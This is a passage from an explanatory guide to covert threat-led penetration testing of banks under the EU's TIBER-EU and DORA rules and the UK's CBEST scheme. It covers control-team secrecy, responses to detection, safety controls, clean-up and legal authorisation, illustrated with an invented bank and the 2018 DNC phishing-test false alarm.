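Purple teaming follows, also within ten weeks of the end of the attack. The two sides may discuss alternative attacks or try them on live systems, including parts of the original scenarios that the testers could not complete. Veldhaven's testers return to the stage that the laptop let them skip. They send modified attachments to a few laptops while the defenders watch, and one gets past the security software. The bank now knows that an outsider could get in this way, which recovers some of the evidence lost through the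 leg-up. It still doesn't know whether the defenders would have noticed on an ordinary day, since this time they were expecting the attack.

Purple teaming after the test became compulsory only recently. The ECB's earlier *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Best Practices* describes the replay as mandatory but purple teaming as only "highly recommended", although some countries required it. *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists mandatory purple teaming among the changes in the 2025 revision.

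Once the test manager confirms that both reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to deliver a summary of the test and a remediation plan. For each weakness, the plan gives the cause, the proposed repair, its priority and expected completion, the staff responsible and the risk of not fixing it. The rules set no time limit for the test manager's check, so closure can take longer than the 18 weeks allowed for the other steps. The participants also give each other feedback on how the test went.

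Finally, the authority issues the attestation. It records the dates, the functions in scope, the length of the attack and whether the firm used its own testers. Flags and leg-ups appear in the summary but are not required in the attestation, so a foreign authority that wants to know how far the testers got, and with how much help, needs both documents.

### How CBEST differs

A CBEST assessment has the same four phases. The Bank of England gives typical durations, while some of the EU figures are limits, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

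| Phase | CBEST | TIBER-EU |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation ("initiation" in CBEST) | About 6 weeks | Up to 6 months |
| Intelligence | About 10 weeks | 4–6 weeks |
| Attack | About 14 weeks, including planning, assessment and review | 2–3 weeks of planning and at least 12 of active testing |
| Closure | About 4 weeks, followed by supervision of the repairs | Usually 18 weeks or more |

The CBEST phases add up to about eight months, but the Bank says the average assessment takes 9 to 12 months. Its 14 weeks for the attack phase include the planning before the attack and the assessments after it, so an attack on this schedule would probably be shorter than the EU minimum of 12 weeks. The Bank sets no fixed minimum, but tells firms to base the length on the scope and to plan a longer test if the scope requires it.

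The regulator has more influence over the choice of targets in the UK than in the EU. In the EU, the firm selects the functions and the authority approves them. In CBEST, the UK scheme, the regulator proposes "important business services" and the firm identifies the systems behind them. The UK definition also covers services whose disruption could threaten the country's financial stability or cause intolerable harm to clients, so it more naturally includes a service that matters little to a firm's profits but a great deal to its customers.

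Leg-ups work much the same way in both frameworks. The Bank calls the practice "de-chaining" because the testers skip a link in the chain of attack. The firm and the testers must agree any leg-up with the regulator and note it in the test report.

The greatest difference comes after the attack. In CBEST, the testers interview the firm's security staff and score its ability to detect and respond to attacks, using numerical and qualitative indicators. The intelligence provider scores the firm's own threat intelligence work in a similar way. Both assessments take place after the attack because asking the questions earlier could reveal the test. The firm is not allowed to vet the results before the regulator receives them.

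TIBER-EU has no equivalent to CBEST's scores, which regulators can compare across firms, and relies more on the defenders' own analysis. The defenders write a report and take part in the replay and purple teaming, so they have more opportunity than under CBEST to learn directly from the people who attacked them. For CBEST, the Bank holds a review workshop for the control group, the regulator and the two suppliers, and does not list the defenders among the participants.

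UK supervisors also stay involved for longer. They discuss the remediation plan with the firm and then track the repairs, which can take six to twelve months or more. A firm that wants one test to count under both frameworks would need at least 12 weeks of active testing and a replay for the EU, and the scored assessments for the UK.

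## How the control team keeps the secret and handles detection

The control team must always know whether the defenders have noticed the attack, but it can't ask them. An analyst who was asked even casually about odd activity on a payment server would know where to look. The team therefore needs members who already hear about serious incidents in their ordinary jobs.

### Who sits on the control team

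The Bank of England wants the control team to consist of a few senior people from the top of the firm's escalation chain, usually with one expert for each system under test. The escalation chain is the series of people who hear about an incident as it grows more serious, typically from the analyst through an incident manager to an executive such as the chief information security officer (CISO). Someone at the top learns of every serious detection and can overrule a response without having to explain why.

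Veldhaven, the invented bank, has a control team of five, led by the head of operational risk. The other members are the CISO, a payments expert, a network architect who does not work in the SOC, and a director of the company that runs the bank's data centre.

News of a detection can reach senior staff late, or not at all if an analyst disconnects a suspicious laptop and closes the case. The European Commission therefore also requires the testers to watch what the defenders do and report possible detections to the control team. If the testers' account stops working, they may know before the CISO that someone has noticed them.

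A CISO on the control team knows that the attack isn't real, so the CISO's decisions reveal little about how the bank's leaders would handle a crisis. The exercise covers the response only until the defenders escalate the incident to someone who knows it is a test.

The Commission wants the team to be as small as possible, and the ECB suggests choosing experts with broad knowledge so that fewer are needed. The ECB estimates that each member other than the leader spends about 250 to 530 hours on the test, including one or two days a week while the attack is being planned and carried out. It acknowledges that members may struggle to do their normal jobs without arousing suspicion, and recommends that they sign a confidentiality agreement, partly for their own protection. A member can then cite the agreement when refusing to tell a manager about the work.

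### Limiting who knows

Everyone involved refers to the test by a code name, which the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* says should be unrelated to the firm's name. The guide also forbids the control group from sharing the final intelligence reports with anyone else in the firm until the whole assessment is over.

Hiring the testers risks revealing the test early on, because orders and invoices pass through departments that have no need to know about it. The ECB lets the control team consult a procurement or legal expert for a single task. The team outlines the process to the expert, explains the need for secrecy, and may ask for a confidentiality agreement. Veldhaven's order describes the work as "consultancy" and gives only the code name.

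The testers' equipment can also give them away. The Bank of England suggests that testers playing a dishonest employee be given real user profiles and devices already in use, which the SOC is less likely to notice.

If a supplier runs some of the tested systems, someone there may also have to know about the test. The ECB advises the control team's leader to approach a trusted contact early and discuss the test confidentially with the supplier's senior management. A few of the supplier's staff can then join the control team under the same duty of secrecy. Including them matters most when the supplier monitors the bank's alerts. Its analysts are defenders and must not know, but one of their managers has to be able to tell the bank what they have found. If nobody at the supplier knows about the test, it might warn its other customers about an attack that isn't real.

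The authority controls who joins the control team. In the EU, the test manager must approve the team's first members and every later change, and the team must consult the test manager before involving any defender. In the UK, the firm needs the regulator's approval to add or remove members. These checks make it harder for a firm to keep adding colleagues until much of the SOC knows about the test.

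### From an alert to a decision

At 2 a.m. on 24 June, Veldhaven's testers queried the payment server. An analyst closed the resulting alert as routine maintenance, but investigating it could have exposed the test.

1. **2:10.** The analyst sees that an ordinary employee account has queried the payment server, suspects a stolen password and calls the incident manager.
2. **2:30.** The incident manager disconnects the laptop, disables the account and classifies the incident as serious. Under the bank's procedures, the CISO must now hear about it.
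3. **2:35.** The testers lose their connection and warn the leader of the control team.
4. **2:50.** The incident manager phones the CISO, who asks for the account name, the machine and the time, as in any other incident.
5. **3:00.** The CISO and the leader compare these details with the testers' log. All of them match, so the control team concludes that the incident is the test.

The control team must now decide whether to intervene. The ECB regards escalation as a key part of the test, because the test is meant to show how the bank responds as well as what it detects. The ECB tells the team to step in only if the response would harm the business or involve outsiders who shouldn't be involved. Disconnecting one laptop does no harm, so the CISO lets the response continue.

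At 3:40 the incident manager proposes shutting down the payment server in case the thief has reached it. That might be right in a real attack, but here it would stop payments needlessly. The ECB gives the shutdown of critical servers as an example of an escalation that is out of control. The leader should then pause the test and deal with the problem while revealing as little as possible. The CISO might tell the incident manager that the evidence doesn't yet justify stopping payments. The control team should still record the proposal, because it is a result of the test even if nobody carried it out.

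The testers have now lost their account. The control team consults them and proposes a way to continue in secret, which the test manager must approve. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) describes two methods:

- **A cover story.** The control team explains the detection as something smaller, such as a local penetration test. The analysts may then be too quick to dismiss the next odd login, which could come from a real thief.
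- **A freeze.** The testers stop until the defenders relax, and then try another route. According to the ECB, a common mistake is to wait and then repeat the method that the defenders have already detected.

The control team can also tell the analyst who spotted the attack that it is a test and ask them to keep quiet. The European Commission allows this if there are strong reasons and the test manager agrees beforehand. The analyst can no longer count as a defender, but the rest of the SOC remains unaware.

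Early detection is a reason to continue the test, because it shows little about the defences further in. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) describes simultaneous tests by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. One organisation's SOC isolated the affected machines within minutes. ExecutiveGov reports that the testers then carried on as if they had already broken in, and that the SOC caught some of their later activity. The testers still took full control of the network. If the test had ended at the first detection, the organisation might have concluded that its defences worked.

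### Calls that leave the bank

If Veldhaven's incident manager wants to call the police, a national incident response team, an information-sharing platform or another bank, the control team has to stop the call. The ECB tells the team to plan for this before the attack starts, because many of these calls would be compulsory in a real incident.

A false report wastes the time of people who may be needed elsewhere. The ECB adds that it could seriously affect current and future tests. A warning to other banks would be especially hard to take back. They might search their own networks for the testers' tools or refuse payments from Veldhaven, and someone would have to tell each bank separately that there was no thief.

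Stopping the call makes the test less realistic. The bank learns that the incident manager decided to call the police at 4:15, but not whether the police could have helped or how other banks would have reacted. It can explore these questions in a discussion exercise after the test. The ECB suggests including senior management and simulating consequences that go far beyond the test. Because everyone will know the crisis is invented, the exercise can reveal gaps in the plans more reliably than it can show how people behave under pressure.

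If the defenders have already brought in outsiders and the control team cannot stop the escalation, the ECB says to halt the test immediately and reveal at least part of it.

### The false alarm at the Democratic National Committee

In August 2018, the Democratic National Committee, which runs the US Democratic Party nationally, reported a suspected attack on its voter database to the FBI. The activity was a security test that the party's Michigan branch had requested. It was a simple phishing exercise, not a threat-led test, but defenders can also mistake a threat-led test for a real attack and report it to the authorities.

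The Michigan Democratic Party wanted to know whether its members would fall for forged emails, so it turned to DigiDems, a group that places technology workers with Democratic organisations. Collier and Cramer report in *A Progressive Tech Fellowship Accidentally Made Everyone Think Democrats Were Getting Hacked* that someone at DigiDems copied the login page of an outside company, NGP VAN, instead of the state party's own. NGP VAN runs VoteBuilder, the voter database Democrats use across the country.

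The security firm Lookout found the copied page on the evening of Monday 20 August. Accounts differ slightly on who then told the DNC. Collier and Cramer say Lookout did, but according to Gizmodo's *DNC Now Says 'Hacking Attempt' Was Just a Phishing Test*, Lookout alerted DigitalOcean, which hosted the page, and DigitalOcean called the DNC. The DNC's chief security officer, Bob Lord, said he heard from both companies early on Tuesday (Barrow, 2018, *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test*).

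The DNC and NGP VAN concluded that someone was about to steal passwords. DigitalOcean suspended the account behind the page, and the DNC contacted the FBI. The DNC also locked every VoteBuilder account unused for more than 90 days, according to VICE's *Democrats scared the shit out of themselves*, so some volunteers could not log in to canvass or phone voters. Late on Wednesday, after the story had made international news, the DNC acknowledged that the apparent attack had been a test.

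Nobody had tried to enter the voter file, although many early reports described an attempt to hack it. The page was online, but DigiDems had not yet used it on anyone. The Michigan party had approved the test, which Lord called "unauthorized", but the DNC had not.

The responders acted reasonably on what they knew. Mike Murray of Lookout pointed out, according to SecurityWeek, that nobody can tell an alarm is false without investigating it. The test lacked a control team member at the top of the DNC's escalation chain. The Michigan party could approve a test of its own staff, but the page imitated a system that the whole party used, so an alarm was likely to go to the DNC. If Lord had known the page's address, he could have recognised it on Tuesday morning, before anyone called the FBI. The people due to receive the emails would still not have needed to know about the test.

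Lord similarly told Barrow that testers must notify other relevant parties. However, telling Lord alone would not have saved the test, because DigitalOcean would probably still have suspended the account unless it too had someone to ask. The DNC said afterwards that it would write new rules for state parties' tests.

### Continuing when the defenders know

If a test cannot continue in secret, testers and defenders may be able to finish it together. The European Commission calls this limited purple teaming and allows it only as a last resort. The control team leader must first suspend the test, and the test manager must approve the change. Time spent on limited purple teaming counts towards the 12-week minimum for the attack.

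The rules are less clear about when lost secrecy justifies limited purple teaming. Article 11(10) of the delegated regulation allows it in exceptional circumstances that put data, equipment or important services at risk. Read literally, this does not cover a test that the defenders have discovered but that endangers nothing. But the ECB includes irreparably lost secrecy among its examples, and says a main criterion should be that an event the control team, testers and test manager cannot control prevents the test from continuing secretly or safely. The test manager must approve each case, so the answer depends largely on how that official reads the rules.

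Recital 23 names three formats, and the ECB explains when each is suitable.

| Format | When it is suitable | What the defenders know | What the bank can still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-and-release | The defenders keep detecting the testers near the end of the test | Someone is testing, but perhaps not the scenarios | Whether the last steps would work and whether the defenders notice them |
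| War game | The defenders discover the test very early | The testers' flags | How well the defenders protect a known target |
| Collaborative proof-of-concept | Testing a weakness on live systems would be too risky or out of scope | The weakness and the planned attack step | Whether that step would work |

Catch-and-release would suit Veldhaven if its defenders kept blocking the testers just before they reached the payments flag. Early in a test, the testers could look for another way in, but a sudden change of method this late might achieve little. Under catch-and-release, the defenders report each suspicious sign to the testers through an agreed channel. If the testers confirm that they caused it, the defenders release the account or laptop and the attack continues. The two sides agree beforehand which machines this covers and which responses the defenders must still carry out. The control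 team makes sure that the defenders don't send the testers confidential information unrelated to the test.

In a war game, the defenders know what the testers want and try to keep them away from it. The Commission sees this format as a way to test strategic decisions in more complex scenarios. If the defenders succeed, that is weak evidence that they could stop an unannounced attack, because they knew where to look. A failure is more informative, because defenders who cannot protect the payment system when they know it is the target would probably do no better without a warning.

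A proof-of-concept is the most limited of these formats. The testers and defenders discuss what an attack step would do and then try parts of it, perhaps on a test system or with dummy data. This can confirm a weakness but cannot show whether anyone would notice an attacker using it. A proof-of-concept can also put the defenders on high alert, so it may be better to wait until after the attack to do one, unless the remaining steps depend on it.

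The control team can tell the defenders about one scenario and keep the others secret. At Veldhaven this would be difficult, because the three scenarios run at the same time and the same SOC watches for all of them. Analysts who learned about the payments attack on Monday would look at Tuesday's alerts about customer records differently. If the bank had run the scenarios one after another, the disclosure would at least not affect those already finished.

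### When a real intruder appears

A control team that expects alerts from its own testers could mistake a real attacker for one of them. Suppose Veldhaven's defenders escalate 20 incidents during the test, 18 caused by the testers and two by real attackers. If the team assumed that every incident was part of the test, it would be right 90% of the time but might hold back the response to both real attacks.

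The control team therefore has to check each incident against the testers' log. The testers' weekly progress reports are too slow for this, so someone who can read the log must be available at night. If the account, machine or time doesn't match the log, the control team should let the defenders carry out their full response, including any call to the police. It can do this without revealing the test, because the defenders already believe the attack is real.

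Even when detected activity matches what the testers did, a real intruder could be responsible. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test in which the testers found a web shell, a small program on a web server that lets someone control the server remotely. It was left over from the organisation's earlier programme for reporting security flaws. The testers used it to get into the network and immediately told the organisation's "trusted agents", the US counterpart of the control team. An intruder could have found the same web shell, so signs of its use would not have proved that the testers were responsible. The prompt report gave the organisation a chance to check whether anyone else had used it.

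Some events are hard to explain even with the defenders' help. In a test at a US federal agency, CISA left the system logs intact so that the defenders could trace everything its testers had done. Once the two sides began working together openly, they separated the testers' activity from other events, which could be signs of unexpected network behaviour or a real adversary. During the secret part of a test, the control team has to do this without the defenders, who may know the network's normal behaviour best.

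The ECB accepts that the control team may have to reveal the test if a real attack is serious enough to need the defenders' full attention. Otherwise, the defenders could waste hours following the testers' traces while the real attacker worked elsewhere. With the test log, they can set those traces aside. Stopping the testers at once also helps, because any activity that continues must come from someone else or from a program the testers left running. The bank can postpone the rest of the test or finish it as purple teaming.

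### When a leak invalidates a test

A test can still be valid if alert defenders detect it, but the attestation is at risk if someone gives the secret away. According to the ECB, this includes cases where the firm or the control team improperly reveals details to the defenders.

The ECB describes its grounds for invalidating a test as indicative, so the test manager has to use judgement. The timing of a leak should matter, because if a control team member mentions the test to an analyst in week 11, the bank still has ten weeks of evidence from defenders who knew nothing. The same remark in week 1 would affect nearly all the evidence. The test manager must warn the control team's leader as soon as the attestation is at risk, so that the team can try to rescue the test.

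A rumour about the test is harder to deal with than an admitted leak, because nobody may know how far it has spread. The control team could check whether analysts have begun to escalate more harmless alerts, but a busy week or a new detection rule could also cause an increase, and a steady rate would not rule out a leak.

A firm that wants to look good also has a reason to leak the test on purpose. In CBEST, the control group must tell the regulator at once if it suspects that the secret is out. The testers and the intelligence provider must also tell the regulator if they suspect that the firm has warned its SOC or the owners of the tested systems to get a better result. That means reporting the client who pays them, but they need the Bank of England's accreditation to carry out these tests.

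## How damage to live systems is prevented

A covert test puts live systems at risk without warning the people who run them. If the testers crash a payment server, the staff who must restart it will look for a hardware fault or a criminal attack, and the control team cannot tell them the cause without revealing the test. The control team and the testers therefore have to prevent most accidents themselves, largely through decisions they make before the attack.

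### What can go wrong

The European Commission warns that a test can interrupt a service, crash a system, or cause a firm to lose, alter or disclose data. Article 5 of the delegated regulation also requires the control team to consider the risks of harm to third parties, harm caused by the defenders, and systems not being fully restored afterwards.

| Harm | How it could happen | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
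| Outage | An attack tool crashes a payment server | Experienced testers, approval before risky steps, power to halt |
| Corrupted data | The testers change a real customer's record | Dummy records, ban on uncontrolled changes, backups |
| Disclosed data | A criminal steals files that the testers copied | Dummy files, secure storage, deletion after the test |
| Shutdown by the defenders | The SOC takes a critical server offline to stop a supposed thief | Control team follows the response and limits it |
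| Harm to other firms | The attack disrupts a supplier that several banks share | Risk assessment that includes the supplier |
| Incomplete clean-up | A program the testers forgot lets a criminal in | List of everything installed, kill switches, removal |

Article 5(2)(e) covers the risk that the defenders will shut systems down. The Commission describes this risk in the same terms as harm by the testers: interrupted activities, corrupted data and effects on third parties. Rules for testers cannot prevent a shutdown, because the defenders are doing what they would do in a real attack. Backups are little help when the data is intact but the service is off. The false alarm at the Democratic National Committee was a small-scale example in which the only disruption came from the response.

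The control team can intervene only if it hears about a shutdown in time. Veldhaven's incident manager proposed shutting down the payment server and waited for an answer, but some security software isolates a suspicious machine within seconds. The team therefore needs to know beforehand which systems the software or an analyst working alone at night can disconnect.

### Controls before the attack

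The control team assesses the risks during preparation, including risks to other firms and to financial stability. It must consult the test manager before testing begins, and must review the assessment if the authority finds that it does not address the risks adequately. The ECB expects the team to update the assessment as plans for the attack develop, for example after the intelligence report and again when the testers finish their plan. In the UK, the testers also write their own risk management plan, which the Bank of England receives with the plan of attack.

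Timing can also reduce the risk. The ECB notes that a detailed timeline lets the control team point out clashes with other work, such as preparing quarterly financial statements. Veldhaven bars the testers from its payment system from 29 June to 2 July, while it closes its half-year accounts.

Before any testing, the firm should check that it can back up and restore the systems in scope, preferably by doing a trial run. Veldhaven restores a copy of its payment database on a separate machine in three hours, which tells the control team roughly how long an outage might last if the testers corrupted the data. But restoring a backup cannot reverse a payment that has left the bank or undo the disclosure of a file.

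The European Commission also sets a minimum standard for external testers. Their manager needs at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two other testers need two years each. The team's members must together have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. The testers must supply CVs, certificates and at least five references, and carry professional indemnity insurance. In exceptional circumstances a firm may hire testers who fall short of this standard, if it takes and records measures to reduce the added risk.

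Even an experienced tester may not know the kind of system a particular bank uses, so the ECB asks testers to show that their skills match the systems in scope, for instance when most of these run on mainframes, the large central computers common in older banks. The bank may learn more about safety from references, because it can ask earlier clients whether anything broke.

If a firm uses its own testers, the Commission requires a leader and at least two others, all of whom must have worked for the firm or a technology provider in the same group for the previous 12 months. It sets no minimum years of testing experience for them, but the authority must consider the standards for external testers before approving them. The UK relies on accreditation and examinations. A CBEST testing company must employ certified managers, whose certificate covers managing risks to operational systems during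 a test.

Article 7 lists what testers may not do:

- destroy equipment without authorisation;
- change data or systems in an uncontrolled way;
- intentionally compromise the continuity of a critical or important function;
- bring systems outside the scope into the test without authorisation;
- disclose the results without authorisation.

These bans mainly cover reckless or dishonest choices. A tester who carefully runs an approved tool and still crashes a server may not have broken any of them, so the bank needs other ways to prevent mistakes.

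### Controls during the attack

The ECB tells testers to work stage by stage and to keep the risk to the firm as low as possible. It also expects them to contact the control team urgently when necessary, for example before they try to reach a flag. Veldhaven requires testers to get the control team leader's approval before they enter a system in scope, and again before they change anything in it.

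The testers log every action, which can shorten an outage but not prevent a crash. If a server fails at 14:07 and the log shows that the testers ran a command on it at 14:06, the control team can stop the testers at once and steer the operators towards a restart. If the log has no matching entry, the operators are probably dealing with an ordinary fault or a real attack. The ECB also wants the testers to share, before the attack, any domain names, email addresses and file fingerprints they already know they will use. The control team can then recognise the testers' traces even if the log is a few minutes behind.

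Weekly progress meetings are compulsory, but testers inside a payment system can do a lot of damage in a week. The ECB also highly recommends daily meetings, especially in critical phases. These meetings cover planned steps as well as completed ones, so an expert can object to a dangerous step before the testers take it.

The control team can halt the test at any time, temporarily or permanently, if the test has caused damage or could cause it. The halt takes effect only when the person at the keyboard hears of it, so the ECB asks for contact details for every tester, not just the manager. Someone may also have to switch off programs that the testers left running.

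If the testers find a critical weakness, the ECB lets the control team start repairs before the test ends, in consultation with the test manager, because a real criminal could use the weakness too. Under a similar CBEST rule for the intelligence phase, the provider must report a major weakness to the control group immediately. If the firm repairs it, the testers may simulate the weakness later so that the repair does not put them at a disadvantage.

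### Proving that a payment could be altered

For each flag, the bank must state what would show that the testers had reached it. A sample in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025) concerns a bank's gateway to SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. The testers must demonstrate the theft of funds by changing the account that receives the money. An example in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Template* (2020), which is now out of date, required only the "ability to initiate unauthorised credit transfer". The Dutch central bank's form, *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document* (2026), also requires a testing activity for each flag but leaves the bank to fill it in.

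The wording matters, because testers could take "demonstrate the theft" as permission to move real money. None of these documents explains how to prove the point safely, so the bank and its testers have to agree on a method. Veldhaven's testers must show that they could redirect a customer's payment without touching one. They could do so as follows:

1. Before the attack, the payments expert on the control team creates a dummy payment of €1 between two accounts that the bank owns. The expert puts a hold on it, so that it stays in the queue.
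2. On 3 July, after the freeze, the testers call the control team leader. They give the payment's reference number, the account they have taken over and the change they want to make.
3. The expert checks that the hold is in place and that saving a change will not release the payment or alert a customer. The leader then approves the step.
4. The testers replace the recipient with a third account that the bank owns. They take screenshots before and after, and log the time.
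5. The expert finds the change in the payment system's own records, cancels the payment and confirms that no other payment in the queue has changed.

If the hold failed, the euro would still end up in one of the bank's own accounts.

The ECB requires clear evidence for the testers' report, such as timestamped logs and screenshots. These are not equally convincing, and collecting the strongest evidence is not always worth the risk to live systems.

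| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot of the payment queue | The testers could see payments | Whether they could change one |
| List of the account's permissions | The account should be able to edit payments | Whether another check would block the change |
| Altered dummy payment, confirmed by the bank's records | The system accepted a change to a waiting payment | Whether a later check would have caught it |
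| Altered customer payment | The system accepted a change to a real payment | Whether a later check would have caught it |

Altering a customer's payment would add little evidence beyond what the dummy payment provides, and it could send someone's wages to the wrong account. The dummy is still an imperfect substitute, because the bank may check a €1 transfer less strictly than one of €1 million, and because the hold prevents the testers from finding out whether the fraud checks would have stopped the altered payment. Veldhaven can examine those checks with the defenders after the attack, perhaps by releasing a larger dummy payment between its own accounts.

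Stopping short of a real attack leaves more untested when a flag threatens availability. The Bank of England lets firms stop the testers at a point from which they could carry out a destructive attack, but accepts that this has less impact than a full test. With administrator rights over Veldhaven's online banking, the testers could probably shut it down, but stopping there does not show whether a standby system would take over or how long customers would be without the service.

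### Removing what the testers leave behind

By the end of the attack, the testers may have left programs on dozens of machines, along with stolen passwords and new ways into the network. Their report must list anything that could still be there, typically with file names, locations and the machines affected. Forgotten tools can be dangerous and can mislead anyone who investigates a later incident.

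Testers must shut down the connections through which they control their programs, remove back doors and other malware, and tell the bank which accounts they took over. They must also securely delete stolen passwords and dispose of the other data they collected, including any copies on their own equipment. That equipment could be a valuable target for a criminal, so the ECB wants the testers to tell the control team before the test attack where it is and how they protect it.

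The European Commission also requires "scope and date kill switches" but does not define them. In practice, a scope switch stops the testers' program from running on machines outside the agreed list, and a date switch disables it after a set day. The Commission lists them among the restoration procedures at the end of a test, but the testers have to build them in from the start.

Date switches are especially useful for backups. Suppose Veldhaven's server fails in 2027 and the bank restores a copy from June 2026, when one of the testers' programs was on it. The program would be restored too, but it would no longer run. The Commission separately requires a procedure for restoring backups that may contain the testers' tools, because a kill switch can fail and does not remove the file.

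The ECB would ideally leave restoration until after the replay and purple teaming, presumably because the defenders can learn from the traces. At Veldhaven, this would leave the testers' programs in place for almost ten weeks, from 24 July to 1 October. The bank could reduce the risk by cutting the programs' outside connections and changing the stolen passwords as soon as the attack ends. It could then delete the files later.

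### Accidents on record

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Industrial Control Systems (ICS) Security* (2015) describes several well-known accidents in industry rather than finance. In one, a gas utility hired consultants to test its office network, and they strayed into a part connected to the system that controlled its pipelines. The test locked up that system, and the utility could not send gas for four hours.

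Two other accidents began with a ping sweep, in which a program contacts every address on a network to see which machines answer. At a chip factory, a sweep meant only to list the machines froze a production system and destroyed $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. In the other accident, a robotic arm about nine feet long swung half a circle during a sweep, although its controller had been on standby.

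The gas utility might have avoided its outage if the consultants had needed approval before entering a new part of the network. The sweeps are more troubling because they are routine on office computers, and few people would have thought to ask first. Banks' systems differ from factory equipment, so these cases are weak evidence of how often bank tests cause harm. But they show that a harmless-looking step can seriously affect a system whose designers never expected anyone to probe it.

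An accident in a covert test at a bank might never become public, so a lack of published accidents would be weak evidence that the tests are safe. Testers are not allowed to disclose results without authorisation, the ECB treats their reports as highly confidential, and the Bank of England publishes findings only in anonymised form. The Commission names crashes and lost data as risks but gives no figures for how often they occur.

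### Where safety depends on judgement

Some of these controls work even if the testers misjudge a situation. A date switch disables a program that the testers forget to remove, and a dummy payment between the bank's own accounts cannot cost a customer money. But kill switches affect only the testers' own programs. If a tester uses a stolen administrator account to run a command, usually only the tester's judgement keeps that command within the test's scope.

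To comply with the ban on uncontrolled changes, testers also need to know what a change will trigger. In some systems, saving a new recipient might also release the payment. The payments expert has to check the step first, because even a tester with five years' experience may never have used this bank's software.

That check happens only if the tester recognises that the action is risky. Suppose, using invented figures, that a test involves 180 routine actions, each with a 0.01% chance of causing an outage, and 20 risky ones, each with a 1% chance. The chance of at least one outage is about 20%. If consulting an expert cuts the chance for each risky action to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to about 4%. But if the testers mistake five of the risky actions for routine ones and don't ask about them, the overall chance is about 8%.

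The test plan cannot cover all of this, because the ECB accepts that testers may improvise with techniques the plan does not mention. Nobody will have assessed the risk those techniques pose to the bank's systems, so the tester has to decide on the spot whether to go ahead, ask or stop.

The control team can halt the test to limit harm that builds up, such as when a tool slowly fills a server's disk or the defenders' response grows more drastic by the hour, but a halt comes too late to prevent a crash that takes a second. Someone also has to notice the harm and decide how serious it is. A leader who halts the test at every odd sign will use up the 12 weeks, while one who waits for certainty may act after payments have stopped. The ECB therefore looks for a leader who is decisive, can work under pressure and ideally has managed a crisis.

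## Who may lawfully authorise the attack

Much of what testers do in a covert test, such as logging in to a payment server with a stolen password, is a crime without permission from someone entitled to give it. A bank's consent makes the attack lawful only on systems the bank controls. Other companies own or run many of the systems a bank depends on, so the control team has to find out who controls each one before the testers touch it.

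### Consent in computer crime law

Under section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by making a computer do something in order to gain access to a program or data, if they know that the access is unauthorised. The offence doesn't require theft or damage. Under section 17, access is unauthorised when the person isn't entitled to control access of that kind and has no consent from anyone who is. Consent to one kind of access doesn't extend to another, so a tester who has consent only to read a payment queue needs further consent to change a payment.

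Penalties rise with the harm. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a London court sentenced two men to five and a half years each for the 2024 attack on Transport for London. Their offence, under section 3ZA, covers unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage, if the person intends the damage or is reckless about it. Testers who crash a payment system might do as much damage, but they do not commit this offence if their acts were authorised.

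The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or beyond what the authorisation allows, and obtain information from it. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a computer's owner from suing.

The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish intentional access "without right" by someone who gets past a security measure, except in minor cases. The owner of a system, or someone else with rights over it, can authorise access. The directive's preamble cites people whom a company assigns to test its own security as an example of those without criminal intent. But the directive sets only a minimum, and national laws differ. The ECB therefore tells everyone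 involved in a test to respect the law of each country it touches, and tells firms to get a thorough legal analysis.

A tester who honestly believes that the client controls a server doesn't know that the access is unauthorised and so should not be guilty under section 1 of the UK act. The tester might still be arrested, or sued for damages by the server's real owner.

### What DORA adds

The duty to test under Article 26 of DORA extends to live systems that a firm has outsourced. If the scope includes a supplier's systems, the firm must take the measures needed to ensure that the supplier takes part, and the firm remains fully responsible for complying with DORA. Article 27 requires testers to have expertise and insurance, to be accredited or follow a formal code of conduct, and to provide an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage the risks of testing.

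Neither article permits testers to enter a supplier's systems against its will. Instead, DORA makes the firm obtain permission by contract. Under Article 30, contracts for technology services that support critical or important functions must oblige the supplier to take part in these tests and cooperate fully.

If a supplier refuses despite such a clause, the bank can try to enforce the contract or move to another supplier, but its testers are still not allowed to break in. The authority's test manager, who approves Veldhaven's scope document, checks that the test would be effective but cannot consent on behalf of the company that runs the bank's data centre.

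Older contracts may not mention testing. The ECB recommends that firms make sure their service contracts allow tests on the supplier's infrastructure, or add such clauses to future contracts. A bank that discovers the omission after the authority notifies it has only six months to complete its preparations, which may be too short to renegotiate with a large supplier.

### Cloud providers, shared suppliers and private phones

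Suppose Veldhaven runs its online banking on rented cloud servers, uses a supplier's payment software that other banks also use, and lets staff read work email on their own phones. Each arrangement divides control differently between Veldhaven and the other party.

| System | Who can consent | What the bank can do |
|---|---|---|
| Online banking on rented servers | The bank for its own accounts, programs and data; the cloud provider for the machines underneath | Follow the provider's testing rules and ask before going further |
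| Payment software shared with other banks | The supplier, within its promises to other customers | Agree a separate test area or join a pooled test |
| An employee's own phone | The employee | Leave it out and use a phone that the bank owns |

Large cloud providers publish rules for customers who want to test their own resources. The rules typically allow many ordinary tests without special permission, but forbid attacking other customers or trying to overload the service. Veldhaven's testers may therefore try to steal the password of the bank's cloud administrator. If they find a flaw in the software that separates one customer's data from another's, they have to stop, because the bank has no authority over that software.

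The provider may also detect the attack and suspend the bank's account. The testers face the same risk on the servers they rent to send forged emails. DigitalOcean, for example, suspended the page behind the false alarm at the Democratic National Committee. An arrangement with a trusted contact at each provider can reduce this risk, but the bank's permission doesn't override the terms on which the testers rent their servers.

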